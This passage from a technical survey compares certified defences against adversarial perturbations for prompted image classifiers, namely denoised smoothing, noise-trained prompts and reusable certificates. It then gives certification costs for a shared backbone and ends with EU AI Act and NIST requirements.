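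The last two rows come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They note that a one-step denoiser misjudges the noise, so the classifier receives the clean picture plus σ times the error. They search for noise that makes this error as harmful as possible and fine-tune the classifier on the results. They tested only 100 pictures, so the gain from 62% to 74% is less certain than it looks. They also left out σ = 0.25, the noise level at which Carlini and colleagues got their 71.1%. Fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights, so one copy could no longer serve every task. Someone with a frozen backbone could try the same training on the prompt and output mapping alone.

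None of these experiments used a visual prompt. In a prompted system, the denoiser would go before the padding or enlargement, so that the prompt and backbone receive a nearly clean image. The denoiser would also have to work on the new task's images, and a diffusion model trained on photographs may not work on X-rays.

### Prompts learned under noise

The other remedy is to train the prompt on noisy pictures and leave out the denoiser. Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *PromptSmooth*, did this for medical versions of CLIP. They learned text prompts, which act as an output mapping, and kept both encoders frozen. Their few-shot version solves

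min over v of the average of L( p(· | x + noise; v), y )

where v is the learned context and the average runs over 16 labelled pictures per class and random noise at several levels. This is ordinary prompt training with noise added, so it takes only 40 seconds.

The table shows certified accuracy in per cent on nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon.

| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
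|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 49.4 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Prompt learned on clean pictures | 66.7 | 16.4 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Custom denoiser | 48.2 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 57.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| Few-shot PromptSmooth | 78.2 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| Few-shot and zero-shot combined | 81.8 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

The second and fifth rows show that noise in training matters a great deal. At radius 0.5, a prompt learned on clean pictures did worse than a hand-written one, while the prompt learned on noisy pictures reached 52.2%. The encoder's features evidently still contain useful information about a noisy picture, and the right prompt can use it.

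The comparison with the denoisers is less fair. At the noise levels used for radius 0.1, the custom denoiser had 55% clean accuracy and the diffusion model 58%, close to the 56.6% of the hand-written prompt. Both therefore probably used hand-written prompts, while few-shot PromptSmooth learned from labelled images. Even with that advantage, it only matched the diffusion model at radius 1.0. A denoiser combined with a learned prompt might beat both, but the paper doesn't test this.

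The last row has the best figures in the table, but the theorem doesn't support them. The zero-shot part learns a new prompt from noisy copies of each incoming picture, as R-TPT and RITA do with crops. The proof requires the same classifier f to vote around both the clean and the attacked picture. But the attacked picture would get its own prompt and therefore a different f, and the vote around the clean picture doesn't constrain that classifier. The owner could repair the proof by making the tuning part of f, with a separate prompt for every noisy copy, but that would take 10,000 rounds of tuning per picture and the results might be much worse.

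Zero-shot tuning also rewards confident predictions, which produce large radii whether or not the labels are right. On chest X-rays with three classes, the zero-shot version had 33.4% clean accuracy at the higher noise levels and 33.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.75. A system that gave every image the same label would produce similar numbers.

The X-ray results suggest that a general diffusion model can be a poor choice. At radius 0.75, certified accuracy with it was 1% on both X-ray datasets, though the custom denoiser also reached only 1.8% on one of them.

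Hussein and colleagues did not test pixel prompts. One could train a pixel prompt on noisy images in the same way, but a fixed pattern can't cancel noise that differs in every copy of an image. It would have to make the backbone less sensitive to noise in general, and fixed patterns had limited success in reducing standard backbones' sensitivity to adversarial perturbations.

### Reusing a certificate for a related system

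Certification takes thousands of passes per picture, so it would help if some of that work carried over from one prompt to the next. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, found a way to do this for a network that its owner has compressed, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits. The method works as follows:

1. Certify the original network and save the random seeds, so that the same noise can be produced again.
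2. Run the compressed network on a smaller number of the same noisy copies, and count how often the two networks disagree.
3. Turn the count into an upper limit ζ on the probability of disagreement.
4. Certify the compressed network with radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and a disagreement bound of ζ = 0.01, the certified radius falls only from 0.32 to 0.31, but with ζ = 0.1 it falls to 0.21. Certification was up to 4.1 times faster because bounding the probability of a rare event takes fewer samples than bounding that of a common one. The method therefore needs two networks that nearly always agree.

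Two prompts on one backbone often don't agree closely. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tried to reuse certificates across 80 text prompts for CLIP. Even prompts with nearly identical text vectors could have quite different values of p. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of images had an already certified prompt that disagreed with the new one on less than 1% of the noisy copies. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, reusing certificates was 1.68 times faster than starting again at low noise, but slightly slower at high noise.

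Storing the image vectors worked far better. A text prompt doesn't affect the image encoder, so Nirala and colleagues stored the vectors for all 100,000 noisy copies and compared them with the new text vectors. This gave exactly the same radius as a full certification and took 1.44 seconds per picture instead of 67, but the vectors take up hundreds of megabytes per picture. Replacing them with a fitted bell curve saved most of that space and was faster still, but the result is only an estimate.

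The same method should work for a learned output mapping if the pixel prompt stays the same. The owner would save the backbone's 1,000 scores for each noisy copy, which takes about 40 megabytes per picture for 10,000 copies, and could then certify any new mapping with little extra computation. A new pixel prompt changes the backbone's input, so the saved scores can't be reused. The seeds still help if the new prompt is a slightly retrained version of the old one and the two rarely lead to different predictions. Nirala and colleagues' experiments cover only text prompts, so they don't show how often this would be true of pixel prompts.

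Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, go further and certify the image encoder's output directly. They average the encoder's vectors over noisy copies and prove that, for any perturbation of length up to ε, the cosine between this average and the clean picture's vector is at least

2 · Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

where S is ½ · (1 + the average cosine between noisy and clean vectors). Any classifier that compares cosines, as CLIP does, can use this limit, whatever its text prompts. A small denoiser and a module that corrects the features raise S without changing the encoder. With both in place and σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the cosine stays above 0.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP.

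A cosine of 0.5 is far too low to protect most CLIP predictions, however. Suppose a picture's vector has a cosine of 0.30 with "cat" and 0.25 with "dog", and the two text vectors have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. By Xia and colleagues' formula, the answer is safe only if the attacked vector keeps a cosine above

√( 1 − (0.30 − 0.25)² / (2 · (1 − 0.8)) ) ≈ 0.997

with the clean one. A guarantee about features is reusable, but it can be much weaker than a vote over the labels of one particular task.

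### One backbone for twenty tasks

Suppose a company uses one frozen backbone for twenty tasks, each with its own pixel prompt and output mapping. It can share some of the evidence between tasks:

| Evidence | How often to gather it |
|---|---|
| The backbone's robust accuracy on ImageNet | Once, as a guide to which backbone to try |
| A proven Lipschitz bound for the backbone | Once, but each mapping gives different radii |
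| A denoiser | Once for each kind of picture, and for each noise level if custom-made |
| Clean accuracy and full-pipeline attacks | For every prompt and mapping |
| Smoothing certificates | For every prompt and mapping, with saved scores if only the mapping changes |

The work on certificates is considerable. Hussein and colleagues' timings, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture, give a rough idea of what it would take to certify 500 test pictures for each of the twenty tasks on a single A100 graphics card:

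| Method | Training | Time per picture | All 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser | None | 280 seconds | 32 days |
| Custom denoiser | 8 hours 47 minutes | 17 seconds | 47 hours |
| Prompts learned under noise | 40 seconds per task | 1.9 seconds | 5 hours |

The company has to repeat the tests for a task if it later retrains that task's prompt, and for all twenty tasks if it replaces the backbone. The test certificates apply only to the test pictures. The company can use them to estimate how many of its customers' later pictures it could certify, but each of those pictures would need its own vote.

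### Legal and standards requirements

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate. It does not require a certificate or set a perturbation budget. Under the Act, a company that changes the purpose of an existing AI system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. That could apply to someone who adapts a general image classifier to a medical use. As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028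 for systems built into products. In the United States, a 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the standards agency NIST offers voluntary guidance and discusses randomized smoothing as a defence, alongside adversarial training and formal verification.
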